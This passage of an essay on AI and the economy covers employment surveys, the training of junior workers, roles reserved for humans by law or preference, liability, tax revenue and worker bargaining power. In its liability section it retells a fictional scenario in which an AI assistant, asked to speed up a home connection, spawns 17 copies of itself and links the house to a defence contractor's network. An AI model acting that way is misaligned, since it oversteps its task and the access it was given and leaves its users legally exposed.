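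Employers' accounts also suggest a small overall effect. The OECD surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 11 countries in 2026. Infobae reports that 11 percent of the firms using AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12 percent of those not using it, while 39 percent of AI users had grown. Of the AI users that cut staff, 9 percent said AI played a major part and 24 percent a minor one. Growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so these figures don't show that AI creates jobs.

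The result was more negative in a worldwide business survey by S&P Global, where the share of firms that had reduced their workforce because of AI was 5 percentage points higher than the share that had increased it (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026, *AI impact on employment 2026*). The two surveys are compatible because the OECD's 39 percent includes firms that grew for any reason.

### Why small effects fit two very different futures

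Suppose AI reduces employment by 0.1 percent this year. If it does the same every year, the total loss after eight years will be 0.8 percent. If the annual loss doubles each year, the total will be about 25 percent. But after two years the totals would be 0.2 and 0.3 percent, a difference too small to measure reliably with any existing survey.

There are good reasons to expect AI to have a modest effect on employment. Many jobs may be strong bundles, meaning that their tasks are hard to separate. In the OECD survey, 71 percent of employers using AI expect no effect on headcount over the next year, according to Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*. Goldman forecasts that AI will displace about 9 percent of American workers over a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026), and many of them would find other work.

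The same data could also fit the early stage of a much larger change. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports an OECD finding that fewer than 10 percent of people use generative AI for work every day. Massenkoff and McCrory estimated that language models could speed up 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but that Claude's use covered only 33 percent. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, better AI may change little until it makes a longer chain or a new division of jobs worthwhile, and then firms reorganise abruptly.

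Firms make little use of AI today, and cost, lack of trust or regulation could keep it that way. Falling employment among experienced workers, or unusually large staff cuts at the firms that use AI most, would be better evidence of a larger change than more layoff announcements. Steady employment would not prove that firms still depend on their staff.

### Where future experts would come from

Junior jobs train future experts as well as getting routine work done. Becker argued in *Human Capital* (1964) that firms are reluctant to pay for skills that employees can take to a competitor, so trainees usually pay for such training by accepting lower wages. AI can undermine this arrangement by making trainees' work less valuable.

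Suppose a trainee accountant earns $50,000 a year, takes up $30,000 of a senior colleague's time and does routine work worth $80,000. The firm breaks even. If AI can do the same work for $10,000, the trainee costs the firm $70,000 a year more than AI would, and even an unpaid trainee would cost $20,000 more. The firm could recover that money only if the trainee later stayed for less than competitors would pay. Each firm would rather hire experts whom others had trained, but all firms would suffer if nobody trained any.

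The hiring data fit this account, though they don't prove it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, which people mostly acquire on the job. In the OECD survey, 47 percent of the employers that linked staff cuts to AI said early-career workers suffered more, while 9 percent said the opposite. But the employers that said early-career workers suffered more make up only 1.7 percent of all firms that use AI. Gans adds that a strong bundle can protect a top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. The next experts might have trained in that job.

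A shortage of experts would develop slowly. A simple example assumes that careers last 40 years and the first ten are training. If firms permanently hired a fifth fewer juniors, the number of experts would stay the same for ten years and then fall by a fifth over the next 30. If firms hired no juniors, half the experts would be gone after 25 years. By then, AI might not need expert supervision, or might train people much faster. The training problem is most serious if AI stays good enough to replace juniors but not to work without experts.

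In that case, experts' pay would rise, and more young people would be willing to pay for training through tuition or long contracts. But this response would come late, because pay might not rise until experts were already scarce, and training new ones would take a decade. AI could shorten that time. Humlum and Vestergaard cite experiments in which chatbots helped less experienced workers most, but doing a task better with a chatbot is different from learning to notice when it is wrong.

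Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) recommends that firms redesign early-career roles around AI. An accounting firm, for example, might have trainees work through a sample of cases unaided and then look for errors in AI's versions. Trainees would still get practice, but firms would still face the problem of who pays for it. Medicine has long faced the same problem, and in the United States the federal government pays teaching hospitals to help cover the cost of training new doctors.

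## Work kept for people by law or by preference

A reserved role is one that law, custom or customers keep for a person, whether or not a machine could fill it. For example, if software could write judgments that experienced lawyers rated as highly as a judge's, courts would no longer need people to write them. The law could still require a human judge to decide each case, perhaps because defendants want to be judged by someone who lives under the same laws.

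A role reserved for people is also a technical necessity if employers would still need people to fill it after the rule was repealed. Hospitals would keep most of their doctors today even without licensing laws, so reserving the work for people has added little to their costs. Such rules become expensive only once machines can do the work, so their long history is weak evidence that they would survive after that.

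### What the law reserves

The law reserves some work for holders of a professional licence, and only people can hold one. Illinois applied this principle to AI in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Under the Act, only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Therapists may still use AI to draft a treatment plan if they review and approve it.

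Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires company directors to be human (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*). The board could still leave most of the management below it to AI. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that software could already control some other kinds of legal entity.

The leading American case on authorship is the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture and named software called the Creativity Machine as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused because authors have to be human, and the appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

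Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the ruling will have little practical effect, since applicants can name the person who made or used the AI. The Copyright Office takes the stricter view that writing prompts is generally not enough to make someone an author. But the only consequence of having no human author is that anyone may copy the work, which may not matter to a company that wants a picture for next week's advertisement.

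Patent law also requires inventors to be human. The US patent office's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) confirms that inventorship depends on who conceived the invention, whether or not AI helped. If an AI system conceived a new drug entirely by itself, the system's owner would have no inventor to name. The owner would therefore have a strong incentive to exaggerate an employee's contribution, which an examiner would find hard to disprove.

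The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores credit. *Article 14* of the Act requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, override their output and stop them. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate.

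The human oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU AI Act do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them in July 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, they will not generally require a person to approve each decision. One employee might oversee a system that handles thousands of loan applications a day, so the duties could maintain some form of human control without keeping many people employed.

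According to Recital 61 of the EU AI Act, AI may support a judge, but the final decision must remain human. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but impose no duties of their own. The Act's binding rules treat AI that assists judges as high-risk, and the European Commission includes software that drafts judgments in this category. A court may therefore use such software if it meets the requirements for high-risk systems.

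### Why somebody has to be liable

If an AI agent loses a client's savings, the client has to sue a person or company that built, sold or used the agent for compensation, because an AI system owns nothing and cannot be a party to a lawsuit. The prospect of paying also gives these people and companies a reason to be careful.

Arbel and colleagues expect it to become hard to identify which AI system made a decision. In their fictional example, a user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant launches 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the systems no longer exist and nobody can establish which one made the decision.

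Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run:

1. The owners register the A-corp and disclose their identities.
2. The A-corp can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
3. The owners give an AI manager a secure digital key. The manager can issue limited permissions to other AI systems, for example to spend up to $100.
4. Anything an AI system does with these credentials counts legally as the A-corp's own act, so an injured person knows whom to sue.

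Arbel and colleagues also argue that the threat of damages would influence the AI managers, because they need money and compute to achieve whatever goals they have. This claim is untested, and it depends on AI systems pursuing stable goals and responding to a possible loss much as a firm would.

Owners of an A-corp would normally risk only what they had invested. If an A-corp with $50,000 in assets did $1 million of damage, its victims might recover 5 percent of their losses. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold the owners of a limited company liable in some circumstances, and that legislators could make A-corp owners fully liable if this power proved too weak. Legislators could also make insurance compulsory, as they have for cars.

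An A-corp needs a human owner but no human workers, and one investor could own hundreds of A-corps. Liability therefore protects jobs less than it seems to. Strong bundles exist partly because clients want somebody to answer for the result, but those clients might accept a well-insured company with no staff.

### When customers want a person

Customers can also keep a role human without any law, by refusing to buy from a machine or paying extra for a person. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment. When a doctor was to do it, 40 percent signed up, compared with 26 percent when a computer was. In another experiment, people were willing to pay more for a human provider than for an automated one, although the researchers told them the two were equally accurate.

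However, much of this resistance came from doubts about quality. Participants worried that a machine would overlook what was unusual about them, and the resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised. This supports Restrepo, who doubts that parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. But the experiments didn't offer anyone such a choice, and they predate today's chatbots.

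A field experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues, also from 2019, measured customers' actual behaviour. A Chinese lender used a chatbot to sell loans by telephone. It sold as many as proficient human staff when customers did not know what it was, but telling them at the start that it was a chatbot cut sales by about 80 percent. Because the service was otherwise the same, this is strong evidence that customers cared about dealing with a human, although the study did not measure what they would have paid to do so.

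It also shows that firms can profit from hiding their use of machines, so the preference protects jobs only if customers can tell whether a person or a machine is serving them. The AI Act's transparency rules, including a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI, began to apply in August 2026.

Preferences for human work are probably firmer where the person is part of what the customer is buying. *The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015) found that people paid more for handmade gifts when they wanted to express love than when they simply wanted the best product. A better machine would not change that. But most purchases are unlike gifts. Somebody who wants a tax return done correctly has little reason to pay more for a human to do it.

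### When the person only signs

When a law requires a human to make a decision, that person may simply sign off on a machine's. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

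The experiment may exaggerate the problem, since real systems rarely make so many mistakes. But rare mistakes may be even harder to catch, because a reviewer who has agreed with the machine 500 times has little reason to look closely at the next case.

Officials may also have little time to disagree with software. In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could overrule it, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, found that they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. Clerks mentioned a lack of time and fear of trouble with their supervisors, which suggests that many of them were not really deciding, although the low rate could also mean that the software was usually right.

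Whether checking is worthwhile for the employer depends on how often the machine is wrong:

value of a check = error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error

Suppose software is wrong in 2 percent of cases, each error costs $1,000, and a reviewer catches 45 percent of the errors. Each check then saves an average of $9, so if it takes $5 of the reviewer's time, the employer would pay for it voluntarily. If the error rate falls to 0.2 percent, the check saves only 90 cents, and the employer keeps the reviewer only because the law requires it. The employer then has an incentive to make the check as quick as the law allows.

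Article 14 anticipates part of this problem by requiring that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. But being aware of a bias does not remove it, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. The same problem would apply to judges who review every output of a decision system, as in the arrangement *Judges-in-the-loop?* examines. To find out whether a judge was making any decisions of their own, a court could include drafts with known errors among those the judge reviews and count how many the judge corrects, much as airports test security staff with fake images of weapons.

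### When rivals drop the requirement

Roles reserved for people are safest where nobody can choose an alternative. A defendant cannot opt for a cheaper criminal court with no human judge, but companies in a commercial dispute can often choose private arbitration. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing, although a human arbitrator still reviews its decisions. American states also set their own rules for professions. A few months after Illinois restricted AI therapy, Utah let a company's AI system renew some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. If patients in Utah got their medicines faster and came to no harm, other states would find it harder to justify the cost of requiring a doctor's approval.

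In war, a commander who waits for a person's decision may lose to one who doesn't. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the words "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

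No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only a general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports. Xi and Joe Biden had gone further in 2024 on the narrower subject of nuclear weapons. A White House statement included their commitment to human control, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

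Both countries could keep the Shenzhen promise, as Bessent describes it, and still leave most decisions to machines. A general might approve one operation in which AI chose thousands of targets. Cheating would also be very hard to detect. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether an officer studied a target for ten minutes or approved it in a second. Each side would have to trust the other while knowing that the other might gain by acting faster.

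American military doctrine already allows for this pressure. A revision from April 2026 describes a future shift from systems in which a person initiates each action to ones in which AI initiates actions and a person monitors them, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The revision also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. It keeps commanders responsible for the results and warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

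The Pentagon has few people to make sure its AI is overseen. A congressional watchdog questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach the department's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

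Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve some decisions for people. The officer who approves the machine's plan would be in much the same position as the Polish clerks, but with less time and more to lose by disagreeing. A government that needs thousands of soldiers to carry out a plan has to consider that they might refuse, but if it needs only one officer's approval, it can choose an officer who will give it.

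## Household income and tax revenue that come from work

A law that requires an officer to approve a machine's plan also protects that officer's salary, but most households live on pay from jobs that no law reserves for humans. Taxes on that pay also provide most government revenue in the United States.

Wages determine how much of the economy's output each household gets, without anyone having to decide how much bread or housing a nurse deserves. The hospital pays the nurse because it needs the work, and the nurse spends the money on what other people have produced. Wages spread income widely because almost every adult can do some kind of work, whereas a small part of the population owns most of the capital. They also support people who don't earn them, including children, who live on their parents' pay, and pensioners, who live partly on taxes on workers' wages.

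### What governments collect from work

The typical OECD government gets about half its tax revenue from work, but the American federal government relies on work more heavily because it has no national consumption tax, as the *Economist* column *Free Exchange* notes. Payroll taxes, which employers and workers pay on wages, bring in about 36 percent of federal revenue, and individual income tax brings in about 49 percent. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, attribute about a fifth of the income tax to business and investment income. Wages and retirement income therefore provide about 75 percent of federal revenue (36 + 0.8 × 49).

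The research organisation RAND estimates that about two thirds of tax revenue comes from labour. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* gives 84 percent, which is too high because it counts all individual income tax, including tax on dividends and capital gains. The article's figure for Britain, 42 percent from income tax and national insurance, also includes some tax on investments.

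American payroll taxes pay for most of Social Security, the state pension, and for part of Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65. Workers build up their pension as they work, and the amount depends on their 35 best years of earnings, so someone who has worked for only 25 years has ten years counted as zero. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that people who went several years without work would get smaller pensions unless Congress changed the formula. They also expect that a large fall in employment would leave many people without health insurance, since employers often provide it. Unemployment benefit runs out after about six months in most states, so it would do little for someone whose whole occupation had disappeared. It usually goes only to people who have worked recently, so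 a graduate who never found a first job would get nothing.

If current workers pay for current pensions, the rate they have to contribute is:

contribution rate = (pensioners ÷ workers) × (average pension ÷ average wage)

With three workers per pensioner and a pension of 40 percent of the average wage, the tax rate on wages needed to fund pensions is 13.3 percent. If employment fell by a fifth, the rate would have to rise to 16.7 percent, which would make people more expensive to employ just as machines were getting cheaper. The government could fund pensions from other taxes instead, but Dynan and colleagues warn that this would weaken the belief that people have earned their benefits, a belief that protects Social Security and Medicare politically.

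### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute released a model by Korinek and colleagues of how AI could change American incomes by 2030. The model divides workers into a cognitive group, which covers management, professional, sales and office jobs and makes up 62 percent of employment, and everybody else. It works as follows:

1. AI becomes able to do or help with some of the economy's tasks, all of them cognitive, and firms use it on some of the occasions when those tasks come up.
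2. Each use makes the work cheaper. AI either makes a worker faster or does the task alone, in which case the pay for the task goes to the owners of capital. New tasks for people may replace some of those that AI takes over.
3. Firms need more computers and other capital. The supply responds only partly by 2030, so the return on capital rises and its owners receive part of the gain from AI.
4. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs look for work in other occupations. Changing occupation takes time and employers are slow to cut cognitive pay, so unemployment rises.

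The gain in productivity is roughly:

gain = labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × how often firms use it × saving per use

In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. The saving of 0.45 is in logarithms, equivalent to a fall of about 36 percent in the cost of a task. GDP rises by more than 3 percent because firms also invest in more capital.

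| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that uses AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
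| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about how capable AI would become and how much people would use it. With the typical answers as inputs, the model gave results close to the substantial scenario.

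Wages outside the cognitive group rise by a third in the extreme scenario because cognitive work becomes cheap and the supply of workers such as electricians and carers then limits output. This result depends on the assumption that robots make no rapid progress, which is the main reason the model stops at 2030. If robots could do electrical work, the only large group of workers who gain would lose their advantage. The division into two groups is also crude. For example, the model counts nurses as cognitive workers, although much of their work is physical.

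Korinek and colleagues' model cannot represent a slump caused by weak demand. For example, it leaves out the possibility that laid-off accountants stop eating out and restaurants then lay off staff. Dynan and colleagues consider lasting weak demand a real risk when income shifts to rich owners of capital, who save more of it. Korinek and colleagues also leave out politics, such as voters demanding a tax on data centres or companies lobbying against one.

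Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who reviewed the model saw its extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought its modest scenario understated what the data already show. Some also doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. The scenarios are most useful for working out who would gain or lose if AI spread at a given speed.

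### When a smaller share of a larger economy is enough

A fall in the labour share from 60 to 45 percent seems to cost workers a quarter of their income. It need not, as Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, argued shortly before the scenarios came out, because labour income is the labour share times output. If the economy would have grown by 2 percent a year without AI, the share at which workers as a group break even after ten years is:

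break-even share = 60% × (1.02 ÷ (1 + growth with AI))¹⁰

With growth of 5 percent, the labour share can fall to about 45 percent before workers as a group lose anything, and with growth of 10 percent, to 28 percent. If the actual share is lower, the difference is the transfer needed to make up their loss, as a percentage of GDP. In one of Tabarrok's examples, the labour share falls to 22.9 percent, but growth of 10 percent a year keeps the necessary transfer to 5.3 percent of GDP. In a gloomier example, growth barely changes, at 2.1 percent, and the share falls only to 56.6 percent. The transfer is then 2.7 percent of GDP, but there is almost no extra output to pay for it.

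The extreme scenario roughly meets this test, because total pay is almost the same as it would be without AI. Workers receive 45.2 percent of a GDP that is 1.324 times as large, which equals about 60 percent of the original GDP. But a large share of pay shifts from cognitive workers to everyone else. Out of every $100 in pay without AI, cognitive workers would earn about $62 and everyone else $38. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn $43, because their wages are 11.5 percent lower and more than a fifth of their jobs have gone. The others earn $57, because there are more of them and their wages are a third higher. More than half of all workers end up worse off than they would be without AI.

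Korinek and colleagues calculate that replacing cognitive workers' lost income would take about 9 percent of GDP a year, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare. The economy's gain is nearly three times these workers' loss, so it would be enough to compensate them. But the researchers note that no government has ever paid compensation on this scale for technological change.

In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), Tabarrok calls this picture too pessimistic. Over ten years, many accountants would retire and young people would train for other work, so fewer people would have to change occupation. Governments have also raised large sums for compensation before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slave owners about 5 percent of GDP when it abolished slavery. The retirement argument is good, but retirements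 would help little by 2030. The precedents are weaker because one was a brief emergency and the other a single payment, whereas cognitive workers would need the money every year.

Tabarrok also proposes moving taxes from wages to consumption. If workers receive 45 percent of income and do 45 percent of the spending, each dollar moved cuts their taxes by 55 cents, so moving taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would cut their taxes by 2.75 percent of GDP. But owners of capital tend to save more of their income, so workers might still do 60 percent of the spending, and each dollar moved would then cut their taxes by only 40 cents. People without a job would gain nothing from the lower wage tax and would pay the higher consumption tax, so Tabarrok accepts that they would need direct payments.

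A bigger uncertainty is how easily the economy can add capital. The main version of the model assumes that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in what firms pay to use capital. If it grew by only 1 percent for each such rise, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent higher than without AI, and the labour share would be 41.2 percent. Total pay would then be about a sixth lower than without AI. If firms could get unlimited capital at today's price, total pay would be about a sixth higher.

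Workers do worst if AI replaces many people but saves little on each task. In one such variant, GDP rises by 7.2 percent, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of that gain. Fast growth therefore helps workers only if it comes with enough new capital.

### If the best-paid workers lose their jobs

Tax revenue can fall even when total pay doesn't, because most income taxes take a larger share of high pay. Suppose a tax takes 10 percent of the first $100,000 and 35 percent of everything above that. A lawyer earning $300,000 pays $80,000. Three electricians earning $100,000 each have the same total income but pay only $30,000 between them.

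RAND therefore focuses on high earners, whose work it expects AI to displace first. The top tenth of American earners receive about half of all income before tax and pay 76 percent of federal individual income tax. Their payments make up roughly a third of all federal revenue. Some of that is tax on investments, which AI would probably make more valuable, so a third is an upper limit on what the Treasury could lose from this source.

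RAND considered four scenarios in which AI displaces 10 percent of employment. The scenarios differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and how much firms pay for AI.

| | Displaced workers find new jobs | Displaced workers do not |
|---|---|---|
| **A few companies charge monopoly prices for AI** | Business taxes rise by 0.8 percent of GDP and labour taxes hold up | Business taxes rise by 0.2 percent of GDP but labour taxes fall by 1.5 percent |
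| **Competition keeps AI cheap** | Labour taxes recover, but falling prices and profits reduce revenue | Labour taxes fall, and falling prices and profits reduce revenue further |

When AI is expensive and workers stay unemployed, the government loses about 1.3 percent of GDP overall. Cheap AI is better for customers but can be worse for the Treasury, because competition turns profits into lower prices. The national debt is fixed in dollars, so it becomes harder to pay off when prices and incomes fall. Whether prices in general would fall also depends on the central bank. RAND's full report, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), recommends using monetary or fiscal policy to prevent such a fall.

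Studies that put more weight on growth reach less pessimistic conclusions about tax revenue. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) estimates that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to US federal revenue in 2030. In that scenario, the economy grows by 3.3 percent a year while labour's share of income falls, according to Axios (*Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026). Earlier booms raised revenue more, because workers received more of the gain and the top tax rate on wages is 37 percent, compared with 21 percent on company profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. The American technology think tank ITIF (2026) expects most displaced workers to find new occupations, as they have in the past, and sees no reason to redesign taxes for a collapse in wages. The studies differ mainly on re-employment, and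 past automation is an uncertain guide to re-employment if AI can also do the new jobs.

RAND recommends several tax changes, starting with the employer's payroll tax. An employer pays 7.65 cents in tax on each dollar of wages, up to a limit, but pays no such tax on software. A worker with a $100,000 salary therefore costs the employer $107,650, so the employer would save money by buying a machine that does the same work for $105,000. RAND suggests replacing this tax with a higher tax on profits, which would require roughly doubling the effective rate on business income. It also suggests taxing capital gains like wages, which would raise at least $100 billion a year, and raising more from taxes on consumption, inheritances and wealth.

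According to RAND, the tax code also favours machines by letting firms deduct a machine's cost before it wears out. Michel replies in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that firms already deduct wages in full in the year they pay them, so deducting a machine's whole price at once treats the two equally. Michel accepts that the payroll tax favours machines. But this advantage may be small in the long run if employers pass the tax on to workers through lower wages.

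Another of RAND's options is a profit tax whose rate rises with profit per worker. This would fall heavily on an AI company with huge profits and few staff, but the company might avoid it by buying a supermarket chain, which would lower its profit per worker without creating any jobs.

### Raising revenue without wages

When a machine replaces a worker, the income from the work goes to someone else, and the government can still tax it. Suppose the government taxes labour income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent. If GDP is 100 and labour receives 60 percent of it, the government collects 18 from labour and 6 from capital, or 24 in total. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 132 and labour and capital receive about 60 and 73, so the government collects about 18 from labour and 11 from capital, or 29 in total. Revenue grows by a fifth but falls from 24 to 22 percent of GDP. To get back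 to 24 percent, the government would only need to raise the tax on capital income from 15 to 19 percent.

Taxing wages more heavily would be much less effective as they became a smaller part of the economy. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood give a formula for the most a government could collect from labour, allowing for the fact that people work less when it takes more of their pay:

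maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = labour share ÷ (1 + responsiveness × labour share)

If a 1 percent rise in take-home pay increases working hours by 0.5 percent, taxes on work can raise at most 46 percent of GDP at a labour share of 60 percent, but less than 10 percent of GDP at a labour share of 10 percent. American governments at all levels currently raise about 25 percent of GDP in tax, so at the lower labour share they would have to raise most of that from other sources.

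Korinek and Lockwood would start by taxing consumption. A consumption tax reaches people who live on dividends, whom a wage tax misses. Unlike a tax on investment returns, it doesn't discourage saving, because it applies equally to spending now and later. Since Americans spend about two thirds of national income on consumption, a rate of 37.5 percent on top of prices could replace all current taxes. A household spending $100 would get goods worth about $73 and pay about $27 in tax. A flat rate takes a larger share of income from poor households, which spend most of what they have, but the government could offset this by paying everyone the same amount. The change would be unfair to retired people, who paid tax on their wages and would pay again when they spent their savings.

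Several proposed AI taxes are consumption taxes. For example, a charge on the text or images that people buy from a chatbot is a consumption tax if businesses using AI in production are exempt. A tax on owning robots or computing hardware, however, is a tax on capital. Korinek and Lockwood advise against such taxes on capital while people are still the main consumers, because they would discourage the investment that makes the economy richer.

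Consumption taxes would also raise little revenue if hardly anyone consumed what AI produced. Korinek and Lockwood imagine an economy in which AI systems own the capital and reinvest most of the output, or in which the capital belongs to a few people who already have everything they want to buy. The government would then have to tax capital directly and decide how much to take each year and how much to leave to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount future consumption, often put at about 4 percent a year.

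For example, if AI capital would grow by 20 percent a year without tax, a 4 percent annual tax on it would leave growth of about 15 percent, and a 15 percent tax would leave 2 percent. The higher tax would raise nearly four times as much in the first year, but the lower one would raise more each year from about the eleventh year on. The best rate depends on how much people value steady consumption over time. It is 4 percent under one common assumption and about 11 percent under another.

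Korinek and Lockwood would tax some kinds of capital income, such as income from bare land or a monopoly, much more heavily at any stage. Even a very high tax on land would not reduce the amount of land, but it is difficult to work out how much of an AI company's profit comes from a monopoly and how much is a normal reward for risk.

Dynan and colleagues estimate how much the taxation of capital matters for American debt. They start with official projections that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent thirty years later. If AI adds a percentage point a year to productivity growth and all the extra income goes to owners of capital, debt reaches about 126 percent. If high-paid workers share the extra income, debt falls to about 81 percent, because the tax system takes about 26 percent of income shared this way but only about 15 percent of income that goes entirely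 to owners of capital. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* concludes from similar results that how a government taxes capital matters more than whether it has a special tax on AI.

These debt estimates are probably too optimistic. In a milder scenario, where AI adds half a percentage point to productivity growth, most of the improvement comes from government spending growing more slowly than GDP. But Congress has usually let many kinds of spending keep up with the economy, and mass unemployment would increase the pressure to spend more. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, which is about 15 percent of 2030 GDP without AI and 11 percent of GDP in the extreme scenario. Growth would therefore make the payment easier to afford, but it would still be very expensive.

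Capital can also move abroad more easily than most workers, so a country that taxes it heavily may lose investment unless other countries do the same. A country that buys its AI from foreign companies might get little from taxing their profits. It could still tax what its residents spend, but residents who had lost their wages and received nothing to replace them would have little to spend.

Public ownership of shares in AI companies would give a government income without a new tax. Companies try to minimise their tax bills so they can pay their shareholders more, and the government would be one of those shareholders. Dynan and colleagues add that a later government would find it harder to give up shares than to cut a tax rate.

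All these methods could replace the revenue that a government now gets from wages, but households would still rely on the government to pass the money on. A government that cuts a benefit doesn't lose any work, as an employer does when it stops paying a worker it needs, so people who live on the benefit need some other way to make the government pay.

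## The power that comes from being able to refuse to work

Workers can make an employer pay them because the employer loses something when they stop working. Leverage is the power people gain from being able to withhold work or cooperation that others need. Their leverage depends on how much replacing them would cost.

### What a replacement does to a wage

Suppose a firm earns 100 with a worker and 40 without her, and she could earn 20 elsewhere. Apart, they would have 60 between them, so staying together is worth an extra 40. If they split that gain equally, her wage is 20 + 20 = 40. The general formula is:

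wage = worker's alternative + ½ × (output together − firm's alternative − worker's alternative)

If a machine that could do part of her work comes on the market, the firm's alternative improves:

| Firm's earnings without her | Her wage | Firm's loss if she left |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 75 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 |

At 80 she has no leverage, because the firm would be no worse off if she left. It may still employ her at a wage of 20 and never buy the machine. Real negotiations seldom split the gain equally, but under any fixed split that gives her part of it, her wage falls as the firm's alternative improves.

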